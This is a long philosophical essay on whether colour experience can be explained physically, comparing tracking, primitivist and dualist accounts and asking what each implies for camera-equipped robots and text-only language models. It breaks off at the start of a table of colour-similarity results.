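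Nonreductive physicalists agree with dualists that experiences are irreducible, but hold that physical facts ground all the facts about experience. Grounding is supposed to be a connection between distinct facts that is stronger than causation, because the first fact could not have held without the second. Its defenders usually explain it by example. The fact that a piece of cheese is perforated, they say, grounds the existence of a hole in it. The Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who thinks the dispute between physicalists and dualists is about whether neurophysiological facts ground the facts about consciousness in this way.

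The last two positions disagree about whether a world could match ours atom for atom but contain no experiences. People in that world, whom philosophers call zombies, would still stop at red lights and praise the colour of tomatoes. Property dualism implies that such a world is possible, and nonreductive physicalism implies that it is impossible. Because the disagreement is about what is possible, a nonreductive physicalist can admit that zombies are easy to imagine.

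### The case for calling it dualism

A primitivist about both sensible properties and the representation relation adds three things to physics: a basic relation of awareness, a range of simple qualities, and principles that link brain states to those qualities. On one possible principle that Pautz sketches, if the neurons in someone's somatosensory cortex fire at an overall rate R, this grounds their awareness of a pain of intensity f(R), where f is linear. Other principles would pair neural patterns with smells and colours so that similar patterns go with similar qualities.

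A dualist can adopt this list by replacing "grounds" with "determines by a law of nature". The two philosophers then agree about who has experiences, what those experiences are like and what the evidence is. Pautz suggests calling grounding "zinging" and lawful determination "blinging". With those labels, it is hard to believe that much depends on which relation holds between activity in V4 and an experience of blue.

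It is also unclear what makes grounding the stronger connection. On Schaffer's account, as Pautz reports it, a grounding principle is necessary because it holds in every world with the same grounding principles. But a law of nature also holds in every world with the same laws. To say that zombies are impossible, rather than merely contrary to law, we have to count breaking a grounding principle as a bigger departure from reality than breaking a law. Pautz thinks this ranking is a convention. He grants that grounding and lawful determination may be different connections, but argues that we cannot find out which of them links brains with experiences.

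In 2010 Pautz argued that primitivists should prefer dualism, though by 2017 he was neutral. Zombies seem possible, and he thought the usual reasons for rejecting this impression, such as the simplicity of physicalism, support only reductive physicalism. He also appealed to Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, though he admitted that it may have exceptions.

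### Irreducible but not contingent

The main answer to the charge is that a property can be irreducible to other properties and still necessarily depend on them. G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define in natural terms, but that two acts alike in every natural respect must be equally good. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon take a similar view of reasons for action. As Pautz points out, a primitivist can likewise say that awareness has no physical definition but cannot vary while all the physical facts stay the same.

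This shows that primitivism about the relation is not dualism by definition, but it gives us little reason to accept the physicalist version. The necessary connection between natural properties and goodness is so plausible because we cannot conceive of two acts that are alike in every natural way but where only one is good. Since we can conceive of zombies, a nonreductive physicalist has to infer the necessity from evidence. But that evidence consists of correlations between brains and experiences, which a contingent law would explain just as well.

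Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, attacks grounding more directly. He claims that we cannot positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless, insentient atoms, and that this kind of inconceivability, if it survives ideal reflection, is a guide to falsity. Physicalists who think that only evidence can tell us what grounds what will reject the second claim, but they then leave the connection between brain and experience unexplained. Zach Blaesi presses this point in a dilemma discussed in the Blog of the APA's *Comment on "Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap"* (2018). Either grounding physicalism leaves an explanatory gap, or its defenders must supply a reductive account of consciousness and so give up a central motivation for the view. Primitivist representationalists can accept the gap, because they never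 promised to close it. But they must be careful about the kind of grounding they choose, since Bader, in *Grounding, reduction, and analysis*, identifies conditions under which a grounding connection implies a reductive identity.

### Which combinations allow physicalism

Primitivism about colours alone implies nothing about minds. John Campbell holds that a tomato's redness is a simple feature of its surface, although it changes whenever the reflectance changes. Pautz suggests that Campbell could explain this with the grounding principle that, necessarily, whatever has a certain reflectance is thereby red. If the connection were instead only a law of nature, the result would be a dualism about surfaces rather than experiences. Some philosophers find this reassuring, because the gap between brains and experiences would then be one of many in nature. Cutter (2022) examines a bolder view, "anti-modernism",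 on which putting irreducible colours back into the physical world solves or dissolves the problem of consciousness.

However, dualism about the colours of surfaces can lead to dualism about minds if experiencing red consists in tracking redness. Suppose that only a contingent law connects redness with reflectance. Then there could be a physical duplicate of our world in which tomatoes have their usual reflectance but no redness. Brain states there would have no redness to track, so nobody would experience red. Our duplicates would lack colour experience even though the representation relation is entirely physical.

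Reductive physicalism is a claim about the properties that things have, so simple colours are no exception to it if nothing has them. But people do have the property of being aware of redness, so that property is an exception if it is irreducible.

| Sensible properties | Representation relation | What follows about experience |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Physical | Reductive physicalism, if the role condition is physical too |
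| Simple, and objects have them | Physical | Physicalism if physical facts ground the colours, dualism if they do not |
| Simple, and nothing has them | Physical | Reductive physicalism is possible, but tracking cannot be the relation |
| Physical | Primitive | Nonreductive physicalism or dualism |
| Simple | Primitive | Nonreductive physicalism or dualism |

A primitive relation therefore rules out reductive physicalism without requiring dualism. Among philosophers who accept both kinds of primitivism, Chalmers is a dualist, McGinn thinks consciousness necessarily depends on the physical, and Pautz is undecided. Those who think objects really have the simple qualities need a second set of principles to connect the qualities with the objects.

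A theory can include contingent laws without being dualist. In *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, Yetter-Chappell describes a physical world made of experiences that exist whether or not anyone is looking. A daffodil includes the yellow that we see, the purple that someone with inverted colour vision would see, and the ultraviolet pattern that a bee sees, each tied to a perspective. Contingent laws connect the flower's molecules with its yellowness, but both are made of experience. This is not a representationalist theory, since perceivers' minds literally overlap with the daffodil, but it shows that the zombie test depends on the assumption that the physical world is not already mental.

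### A simple concept of a physical property

A physicalist can also hold that our concept of redness is simple but redness itself is a reflectance, a view Chalmers considered and rejected. This is primitivism about how we think, so it is compatible with reductive physicalism as long as the representation relation is physical too. One could likewise hold that our concept of that relation is simple but the relation itself is physical.

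Pautz objects that colours have a feature that reflectances lack. If you start with a colour and keep moving to something almost exactly like it, you will never reach something that is not a colour, such as a musical note. But if you start with the disposition to reflect photons and gradually change the laws of nature, you will eventually reach a disposition to reflect a slower particle that is not a photon.

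The physicalist can reply that we judge the first series by how colours look and the second by physical theory. If redness is a reflectance, small physical changes might lead from colours to properties that are not colours, and we could not tell this by looking at colours. The reply is consistent, but it again assumes that experience does not reveal the nature of what it presents.

Pautz has a further worry about such identities. People who learn that water is H2O usually also learn an ordinary physical fact, such as what the stuff they call "water" is made of. Someone who already knew every physical fact, including how people use words, would have no such fact left to learn. Yet it would still seem to be important news that a certain reflectance is redness. A physicalist has to reply that only the concept is new, as in the case of the scientist who has never seen red.

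### How long is the list of principles?

Physicists hope that the basic laws are few and simple. Dualism adds laws connecting brains to experiences, and Pautz argues that nonreductive physicalism adds just as much complexity, because it needs one grounding principle for every law that the dualist needs. Reductive physicalism needs neither the extra laws nor the grounding principles.

At best, there might be one short principle for each kind of quality. Robert Adams argued in 1987 that even this may be too optimistic. Smells, for example, may not have a single objectively correct arrangement for a formula to use. And if fundamental principles can mention only fundamental things, a principle about one neural pattern would need an enormously long description of particles.

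The length of the list also depends on where the qualities are. If molecules ground the smells we experience, similar molecules will often ground very different smells, and Pautz thinks the principles would be endless and irregular. Someone who thinks smells exist only in the contents of experience can connect them directly with patterns in the brain, which match smells better than molecules do.

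In defending grounding, Schaffer claims that anything grounded in physical facts adds nothing to the complexity of a theory. Pautz asks us to imagine two philosophers who both believe that a hallucination involves a red, round mental image. One says that the brain grounds the image, and the other says that the brain produces it by a law. It would be odd if the image made only the second theory more complicated. Similarly, suppose there are three basic laws of physics, and someone reclassifies them as grounding principles, so that the first state of the universe grounds every later state. There would still be three principles, and physics would be no simpler.

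Schaffer also argues that grounding makes nature more uniform. He thinks that mountains, and perhaps holes, are irreducible too, so physical facts would ground experiences just as they ground everything else. Pautz replies that a few very general principles could cover mountains and holes, such as the principle that every physically definable property grounds some further property. No principle that general determines which neural pattern goes with the smell of mint, so the principles for brains would still be a special case.

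The most promising reason to prefer grounding is a difficulty for dualists. Schaffer argues that fundamental laws do not mention high-level properties such as the firing of neurons. Physicists now widely reject a version of quantum mechanics on which "measurement" changes how a system evolves, partly because measurement does not belong in a basic law. In the law linking a neural property to experience, the dualist could replace that property with a list of every arrangement of particles that could realise it, but the law would then contain a vast number of alternatives. Grounding can instead work upwards in stages, from particles to neurons and from neurons to experiences.

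Pautz answers that a basic law about something complex is at least possible. For example, there could be a world in which any system that reaches a certain level of organisation vanishes. In his view, the real objection to such laws is that they would be complicated and unlike the other laws, and the same is true of grounding principles about brains. Schaffer's argument may still give some reason to prefer grounding, if basic laws of nature and grounding principles play different roles, but it does not shorten the list.

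### Does redness have to exist?

If awareness is a relation to redness, and nothing is red, then it seems that redness must exist as an abstract property. This is a commitment about properties, and it doesn't make someone a dualist about the mind, any more than believing in numbers does. Some philosophers, such as Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici, accept that experiences represent things as red or round but are reluctant to say that this relates us to an abstract property.

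Pautz replies that someone whose experiences were all hallucinations could still learn from them that roundness is more like ovalness than like squareness. This seems to be a truth about the shapes themselves, and he thinks nobody can restate it as a truth about particular round things. But he allows, as he did in answer to Papineau, that representationalists might state their theory without abstract properties. So primitivists may not need such properties, although they would still need the principles that connect brains with experiences.

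### What makes the driver brake

A driver sees a red light and brakes. A state of the driver's visual cortex, N, leads to the movement of the foot, and physical causes seem to be sufficient at every step. If the experience of red is distinct from N, it seems either to have no effect or to be a redundant second cause of the movement. This familiar objection to dualism applies equally to nonreductive physicalism, on which the experience is also distinct from N.

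Nonreductive physicalists can answer by appealing to a common view of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If we hold the grounding principles fixed, then without the experience, N would have been absent too and the driver would not have braked, so the experience was a cause of the braking. But dualists link N to the experience by a law of nature, and we usually treat laws of nature as less fixed than grounding principles. On their view, then, the closest situation without the experience is one in which N still occurs, the law fails, and the driver brakes anyway.

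Pautz points out that dualists can define a slightly different relation, causation*, by treating the laws that link brains with experiences as no less fixed than grounding principles. On this definition, the driver's experience causes* the braking. Nobody can tell by introspection whether an experience causes a movement or merely causes* it, so Pautz thinks mental causation gives us no reason to choose grounding over dualism.

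Tracking theorists identify the experience with something physical, but on Dretske's theory that includes the evolutionary history of N. His theory can still pass the test. The closest situation in which the driver does not see red is one in which the light is green and human evolution is the same, and there the driver would not have braked. But the test may be too easy. If you bought a drink from a vending machine with a genuine coin, you might not have got the drink without that coin. Yet the machine responds only to size and weight, so a perfect forgery would have worked as well. N's history seems to be like the coin's origin in the mint, since Swampman, who has no evolutionary history, would brake just as promptly.

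Dretske replies by distinguishing what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger has that effect. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ringing, but the electrician's earlier work explains why pressing it has that effect. Similarly, N triggers the braking, and the fact that N indicated red can explain how N came to control the driver's foot. This works well for what the driver has learned, because N acquired that control during driving lessons in which it indicated red lights. It works less well for the experience itself, because Dretske traces sensory content to evolution. Natural selection can explain why there are people with states like N, but it is much less clear that it explains why this driver braked.

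If a cause must be the property that produces the effect, the neural state N is the best candidate, and tracking theorists face much the same problem as primitivists. The causal objection then favours Papineau's view that experiences are neural states. If it is enough that the driver would not have braked without the experience, then tracking theorists and nonreductive physicalists can both count experiences as causes, and dualists can too with a small change to the definition.

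## What each view requires of a machine with sensors

Engineers can build a machine that stops at red lights but has no neurons or evolutionary history. Whether anything looks red to the machine depends partly on which account of experience is right. Defenders of these accounts have written mostly about people, so most of what the accounts imply about machines has to be inferred from their definitions.

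Suppose a robot sorts objects on a table. Its camera has three colour channels, which feed a neural network that engineers trained on labelled images. Whenever a red surface is in view in reasonable light, a certain pattern of activation, Q, occurs in the network. The robot uses Q to decide what to pick up, and it can store Q in memory.

We will assume that Q also meets whatever role condition a theory sets. How much this assumes depends on the theory. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, discusses a 2017 proposal by Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, under which a self-driving car could be conscious if it had several input and output modules, a memory and a central hub connecting them. Other theorists require much more. The remaining question is which quality, if any, Q makes the robot aware of.

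### If covariation is enough

The robot's state Q seems to meet Tye's covariation definition. If it also meets the role condition, his account implies that tomatoes look red to the robot. This is an inference, but Tye did want the account to cover creatures without ancestors, such as Swampman.

The robot's red may differ slightly from ours, because most cameras group reflectances a little differently from our eyes. Suppose one surface reflects 30 and 80 per cent of the light in two neighbouring bands, and another reflects 50 and 60 per cent. A camera channel that counts both bands equally gets 110 from each surface. A cone that counts the second band at half strength gets 30 + 40 = 70 from the first and 50 + 30 = 80 from the second. We could use that cone's response to distinguish two surfaces that produce the same response in the camera channel. Training on human labels would bring the robot's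 categories close to ours, but it could not restore a difference missing from the camera's output.

A counterpart of Inverted Earth is also easy to build in a machine. If a technician swaps the wires from the red and green channels before training, the network learns with the wires swapped, and Q still ends up responding to red surfaces. If the technician swaps them after training, then, roughly speaking, green surfaces will cause Q. An engineer would call the first swap a quirk of the design and the second a fault. But that distinction depends on the network's history, so a covariation theorist who defines optimal conditions without reference to history cannot use it.

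Covariation is also easy to achieve. Three light sensors and a threshold rule can track red tolerably well, so the role condition alone must rule out experiences in such a device. Schwitzgebel raises a related worry, "the Problem of Minimal Instantiation", about most functionalist theories of consciousness. Very small systems seem to meet these theories' criteria, but few people want to call those systems conscious.

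### Can design or training confer the right function?

Dretske's theory requires that Q have the function of indicating red, so it matters where the function came from. He distinguishes conventional functions, which people assign, from natural ones, which a thing has regardless of what anyone intends. A speedometer represents speed because its makers gave it that function. Dretske does not think this kind of representation amounts to experience. He was also sceptical about computers generally, and argued in a 1985 lecture that they do not even add, because the meaning of their symbols does not affect how they process them.

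If an engineer had written Q's response to red by hand, Q's function would be like the speedometer's. Training is a harder case because nobody decided that this pattern should go with red. A program showed the network an image, measured the error in its answer, adjusted each connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Q is there because responding to red surfaces reduced the error, which seems much like the history that gives a biological trait its function.

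Training could give a network functions even though engineers chose what would count as an error. People also choose which dogs to breed, and a bloodhound's nose presumably still has the function of detecting scents. A better objection is that natural selection works on variants that actually existed and competed, whereas this kind of training calculates which small change would help and makes it. Neander's definition mentions selection, so the network may have no functions under it. Training would be enough under a looser definition, which says that something has a function if it is there because of what it does. A theorist who insists on competition would have to treat a robot differently if its makers had bred thousands of networks and kept the best, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether anything looks red to the robot.

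Dretske's account raises a further difficulty because it reserves experience for states with innate functions. If training is a kind of learning, Q has only a learned function, and the robot might have something like a belief that the tomato is red without the tomato looking any way to it. A defender of robot experience could reply that training is more like evolution, since the robot's connections are fixed by the time it leaves the factory and are from then on as innate to it as our cones are to us. Dretske's definition of a function doesn't seem to determine which comparison is right.

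Even if Q has a natural function, it may not be the function of indicating red. If the engineers trained the robot to pick ripe tomatoes, Q could have acquired the function of indicating ripeness. If they rewarded it for matching people's labels, the function might be to indicate what people call red. The same problem arose for the primate and its fruit. In the robot's case, engineers can at least investigate it by checking which images the network was trained on and retraining it on others.

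### The distances between its states

On the structure-matching theory, the robot experiences whichever colour best fits Q's place among its other states, so detecting a colour is not enough to experience it. The table gives invented distances for two networks that identify purple, blue and green surfaces equally accurately. The distances measure how different the networks' activation patterns are.

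| Pair of surfaces | How different they look to people | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and blue | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue and green | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Purple and green | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Network A's distances match the human ones exactly. Network B's would match too if its response to purple surfaces stood for green and its response to green surfaces stood for purple. So if these were the only colours, and the colours themselves had the structure that people report, the theory would imply that grapes look green and leaves look purple to the robot with network B, even though it would sort every grape and leaf correctly. With more colours the match would be less exact, but two robots could still detect colours equally well and see different ones.

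Training might also leave no structure to match. A network that only has to sort colours into separate categories gains nothing by keeping orange nearer to red than to blue, so its categories could end up equally far apart. Many assignments of colours to states would then fit equally well. A defender of structure matching could say that the robot experiences colour but no particular colour, or that it is indeterminate which colour it experiences. The first option is hard to imagine for a whole visual field, and Pautz thinks the second is incoherent.

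It is also unclear which distances to measure. A network has many layers, and the similarities between states in one layer may differ from those in the next, as they do between visual areas V1 and V4 in the brain. Digital computers add a complication that brains do not obviously share. If the robot stores an activation level as an eight-digit binary number, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. These levels are adjacent, but their stored patterns differ in every digit, while the patterns for 0 and 128 differ in only one. Two states can therefore be close in the robot's computation but physically very different. Someone who says that internal structure fixes experience has to say which structure counts.

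### What Pautz's laws would have to mention

For Pautz, what the robot Q is aware of depends on its internal state, so its response to red surfaces does not settle the question. He states his sample laws and grounding principles only for brains, and there are at least two ways to extend the principles to a robot. If they are about neurons as such, Q is aware of nothing, however well it sorts. They may instead be about an abstract pattern that neurons happen to realise, in which case a robot with the same pattern would be aware of the same quality. The studies of V4 and the smell cortex cannot show which reading is correct, because every subject had neurons.

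Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that the laws depend on every detail of our neurons. In a universe with around a trillion galaxies, he thinks it would be suspicious if only creatures built like us were conscious. Creatures elsewhere that cooperate and plan as richly as we do probably do not share our exact neurobiology, so consciousness plausibly does not require it. As Schwitzgebel says, this does not show that silicon would suffice, since life everywhere might share some feature that computer chips lack. The argument is also about creatures with rich social lives, which the sorting robot does not have.

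Networks A and B closely resemble Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, and engineers could build them. But Pautz's inference about the two men relied on a regularity in human brains, that similar neural patterns go with similar experiences. Nobody has found such a regularity in machines, because nobody knows what any machine experiences. A Pautz-style theorist should therefore say that the two robots might see different colours, or no colours, and that their similar detection records are not evidence either way.

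### Chalmers and the silicon brain

Chalmers has said much more about machines. He is a dualist, but he thinks the laws connecting the physical world with experience depend on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. His principle of organisational invariance is that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly similar experiences, whatever they are made of. He claims only that this is a law of our world, not that it is true in every possible world.

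Chalmers argues for it by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Your behaviour stays the same throughout. If the final silicon system had no experience, your experience must have either vanished at some particular chip or faded gradually. Chalmers finds it implausible that one chip could make all the difference. If your experience faded, at some stage you would insist that the tomato looked vivid red when it looked a washed-out pink to you, so you would be badly wrong about your own experience while thinking normally.

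A second version is about which colours you see. Suppose silicon would give you a different colour experience from neurons. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of your visual circuits beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flipped the switch, your experience of a tomato would change between red and blue, but you would notice nothing because your organisation would stay the same. Chalmers thinks it is far more reasonable to conclude that the experience would not change.

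Schwitzgebel reports two objections. First, the chips guarantee that you will go on reporting normal experiences whether or not you have them, so this may be a case where we should not trust such reports. Second, the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that chips like these may be impossible, because a neuron responds to diffusing gases, blood chemistry and slow changes inside the cell, and perhaps only another neuron could copy all of that. Cao's objection weakens the principle's usefulness more than the principle itself, because if only a brain can have a brain's organisation in full detail, the principle may be true and still imply nothing about computers.

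The sorting robot is not organised like a human being, so Chalmers's principle does not imply that it sees what we see, or that it sees anything. The principle implies only that another robot with the same organisation would have the same experiences, if any. Chalmers needs further laws to specify which kinds of organisation go with redness.

If those laws did give the robot a colour experience when Q occurs, then on Chalmers's two-stage view tracking would matter only to whether that experience was accurate. If Q presented perfect greenness, the robot could see every tomato as green, be right by the ordinary standard, and sort tomatoes perfectly. Chalmers's own example is about communities of people, but his view implies the same for the robot.

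He has expressed a fairly open view of artificial experience in general. In 2023, according to Schwitzgebel, he put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. He also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which concludes that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. The report relies on features of a system's processing, such as a global workspace, and neither its conclusion nor his 2023 estimate rests on tracking.

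### Copies, simulations and accidents

The theories differ further when the robot's history changes. In the table, "accidental twin" means a robot whose connections happen to have the same strengths as the original's, just as Swampman's molecules happen to match yours. The first two rows assume that the original robot sees red, and every entry is an inference from the theory.

| | File copied from the trained robot | Accidental twin | Trained only in simulation |
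|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation, without history | Sees red | Sees red | Sees red |
| Function | Sees red, if copying passes on functions | Sees nothing | Unclear what Q represents |
| Structure matching | Same as the original | Depends on the account of tracking | Depends on the account of tracking |
| Pautz | Same as the original | Same as the original | Same, if its internal states are the same |
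| Chalmers | Same as the original | Same as the original | Same, if its organisation is the same |

A function theorist can say that a copied file sees what the original sees, even though it has no training history of its own, if copying counts as a kind of inheritance. A person's eyes have their functions because of what her ancestors' eyes did, and the copy has its connections because of what the original's did. A robot whose memory matches the original's by accident has inherited nothing from it. Tomatoes could therefore look red to one robot and no way at all to the other, even if both came from the same production line and every number in their memories was the same. Many people find this verdict hard to accept about Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person formed by chance. It may be easier to accept about a robot, but perhaps only because we doubt that either robot sees anything.

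The simulated upbringing is harder for the tracking view to handle, because a simulated tomato has no reflectance. The graphics program stores three numbers for the tomato's surface, multiplies them by three numbers for the simulated light, and sends the results to the network in place of a camera image. During training, Q therefore indicated stored numbers. If its function is to indicate those numbers, the robot misperceives the first real tomato it meets as part of a graphics program. If its function is to indicate a pattern in the incoming signal, the robot sees its own input rather than the tomato.

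The function theorist could say that Q has the function of indicating red surfaces because the engineers used the simulation to prepare the robot for them, but that would make the function conventional, like the speedometer's. The theorist could also say that Q acquires the right function once the robot is at work and its makers keep it because it handles real tomatoes well. Lalor's version of the theory allows something similar for Swampman. The robot would then sort tomatoes successfully for a while before they looked red to it, and they would begin to look red without any change inside the robot.

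A covariation theorist can avoid the conclusion that Q represents the stored numbers only by defining optimal conditions without reference to Q's history. If optimal conditions are those that prevailed for most of Q's existence, they are the conditions in the simulation, and the covariation theory also implies that Q represents the stored numbers.

### Where surveys of machine consciousness put these theories

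Recent work on whether AI systems are conscious barely covers these questions. Schwitzgebel gives tracking theories no chapter of their own. He lists intentionality, with a reference to Tye, among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and he groups Tye's later work with global workspace theories, presumably because of the role condition. He also doubts that Tye's argument applies to machines. Tye goes through kinds of human experience, including pains and moods, and argues that each represents something. Schwitzgebel objects that even if Tye is right about all of them, they are a narrow basis for a claim about every possible subject. If Schwitzgebel is right, a robot might have an experience that represents nothing, and we would not find it by asking what Q tracks.

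*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws fourteen indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories and checks AI systems against them. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin and colleagues, 2025) defends the method further. Most of the indicators concern how a system processes and shares information, which is what the role condition covers. Meeting them might show that Q is conscious without showing what it is an experience of. One indicator, a smooth and sparse code that arranges a system's perceptual states in a quality space, is more relevant to the dispute about qualities. Networks A and B could both satisfy it while arranging purple, blue and green differently.

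The method also fits some representationalists' views better than others. Its working assumption is that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Externalist tracking theorists deny that computations alone determine what an experience is like, so on their view someone who examined only the robot's program could not tell what it saw, even with the right theory. Chalmers's principle is much closer to the assumption, though he ties experience to the causal organisation of the physical system that runs the program.

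How finely to describe that organisation is another open question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that theories of consciousness favour different indicators because they describe systems at different levels, and it adds theories on which the relation between an organism and its environment matters. Tracking theories seem to belong in this group. Networks A and B count as the same system at the level of which surfaces they can identify, but not at the level of their activations.

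Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently say whether AI systems can be conscious, partly because one theory may count a system as conscious and another may not. Assuming that the robot meets every role condition removes that disagreement, but the theories still differ about whether tomatoes look red to it, green, or no way at all. They differ even though engineers can record every activation, measure every distance between the robot's states and replay its whole training, which nobody can do with a person.

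## Whether language models trained on text track sensible qualities

A sorting robot has a camera, so its states at least respond to light from red things. A language model trained only on text has no such input. It turns each word or part of a word into a vector (a long list of numbers), transforms the vectors through many layers, and predicts the next word.

Suppose a pattern of activation, W, occurs in a language model whenever the text describes something as red, whether the words are "red", "crimson" or "the colour of a ripe tomato". W is also indirectly linked to red things, because many of the people who wrote about tomatoes had seen some. W might therefore track redness, track only text about redness, or track neither. What W tracks is a separate question from whether the model is conscious.

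### Reading about a tomato

On Tye's definition, a state W represents redness if and only if, in optimal conditions, W would occur when and because something is red. For an eye, that thing is a surface in view. For a language model, the nearest counterpart is whatever the text describes. If all writers were honest, had good eyesight and always mentioned colours, W would occur when and because the thing described was red. But W would also occur when and because the text described the thing as red, so being red and being described as red both satisfy the definition.

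Vision has a similar ambiguity, because R, the brain state that red surfaces normally cause in us, also depends on the light that reaches the eye. A tracking theorist can argue that R represents the surface because quite different light causes R at noon and under a lamp, and the red surface is common to both cases. The same argument gives a different result for W, because the quite different strings of letters that cause W all describe something as red. A description of a fictional red dress causes W as well as a description of a real one does, and this isn't an error, whereas a white wall causes R only when something has gone wrong with the lighting or the eye.

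On the covariation definition, a language model's states seem to track talk about redness rather than redness itself. A theorist could avoid this result by counting only factual writing as optimal conditions. But the training text mixes fact with fiction, and it is hard to see what makes factual writing the standard for the model, apart from our own interest in facts.

Dretske's strict notion of indication leads to the same result. Writers lie, invent things and make mistakes, so a description of something as red does not guarantee that it is red.

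### What training selects for

Function theorists also ask why W is in the network. During the first stage of training, W persisted because it helped predict words. It would have helped just as much if all the writers had been wrong about tomatoes in the same way, so the function it acquired seems to concern text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a more generous view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The problem is how a network's vectors could be about anything beyond patterns in language. The paper distinguishes five meanings of "grounding", in which a word is linked to sensory images, other words, what two speakers both understand, a store of facts, or the thing it stands for. Only the last, referential grounding, solves the problem, because the others link one representation to another.

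They illustrate the difference with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But it would have learned from records that people left behind, just as a language model does, so rich sensory data would not by itself make its states about footballs.

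In a later Brains Blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected because carrying that information was useful. Text can meet the first condition through a long causal chain. We also rely on such chains when we learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, though a language model depends on them entirely.

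For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps produce true answers, its success depends on how the world is. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, networks that learn to predict moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board.

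The board game is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the position, whereas sentences about a tomato do not determine its colour. The appeal to fine-tuning also has a gap, because people who grade a chatbot's answers reward what they believe. If they were wrong about tomatoes, training would favour the wrong answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that graders are usually right about tomatoes because they have seen them, and that natural selection also works through imperfect signs of what matters.

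A theory based on use might help them more. Suppose a model reads a manual and tells someone to press the red button. The advice works only if the button is red. On Millikan's account of alarm calls, a signal's content depends on the conditions under which it helps the animal that receives it. Here the receiver is a person. If training kept W because it led to useful advice, W could come to represent redness. But W would then be like an alarm call or a word, which can represent a leopard without perceiving one.

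Two readers object in the comments on the post. Wolfgang Stegemann argues that no causal relation, however complicated, amounts to meaning, because a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both examples, because they don't claim that a system whose states have content must understand anything. But then their conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them does little to show that anything looks red to the system.

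Other replies concern how much reference a text-only model can have. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, allows language models only a derivative form of reference, acquired through language. This seems about right for W. Even if W refers to redness, it does so more as a belief does than as an experience. Dretske ties experience to the innate functions of a sensory system, and a text-only model's sole input system receives pieces of words.

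### Thinking about red without seeing it

Harnad and others have argued that a symbol for red means nothing unless the system that uses it can see red. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the general principle behind such arguments, that a being can think only if it has been able to sense at some time. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", which thinks but has never had senses or mental images. Such a being seems conceivable, and he looks for a hidden reason why it might be impossible.

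Some psychologists hold that sensory representations partly make up all our concepts. Chalmers thinks this is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and that even if it were true of every human concept, other kinds of thinker might differ. Others claim that all thought depends on the environment, the body or action. He replies that the evidence supports this for some thoughts but not for every possible thought. A pure thinker could therefore do arithmetic, think "I exist" and form abstract hypotheses about what causes its thoughts.

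A pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, could not fully grasp redness. Its concept of red would be like that of a scientist who has never seen red. A language model is closer to what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, which can also exchange sentences with people. Such a being could use the word "red" knowledgeably and refer to redness by relying on a community that has seen it, but it would still lack the understanding that comes from colour vision. Chalmers does not argue that actual language models think, only that a lack of senses would not prevent them from thinking.

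This fits Chalmers's two-stage view of experience. A text-only system might refer, through other people's words, to the physical property that makes tomatoes ordinarily red, but it would have no acquaintance with perfect redness. Chalmers and Rhee reach similar conclusions about the word "red" from different starting points.

*Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT about meaning and understanding, holds that language models completely lack the sensorimotor connection that lets people link words to things. It suggests that the models' coherence may come from constraints within language itself. If so, a model could learn a great deal about how colours resemble one another from the way people write about them.

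### How much colour structure there is in text

People use "orange" and "red" in similar sentences more often than "red" and "green", so a network that learns which words appear in similar contexts might arrange colour words roughly as we arrange colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this on three early models trained only on text. They put colour words into hundreds of matched sentences about skirts, fans and other objects, and averaged the resulting vectors for each word. They then compared the similarities among the vectors for 18 common colour words with the distances between those colours in the colour space CIELAB.

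For BERT, one of the three models, the rank correlation reached 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. A simple linear formula could also recover much of a colour's position in CIELAB from BERT's vectors. But counting which words occur within three words of each colour term gave a correlation of 0.17. Some of the structure is therefore easy to find in text, and these early models contained only a rough version of it.

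Later studies asked chatbots to judge similarity directly. Marjieh and colleagues compared models with people across six sensory modalities and found correlations as high as 0.8 for colour. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a harder test. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the web colour codes for 93 colours and asked how similar each pair was. A program then looked for the pairing of human and model colours that best preserved the similarities, without being told which colour was which.

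| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
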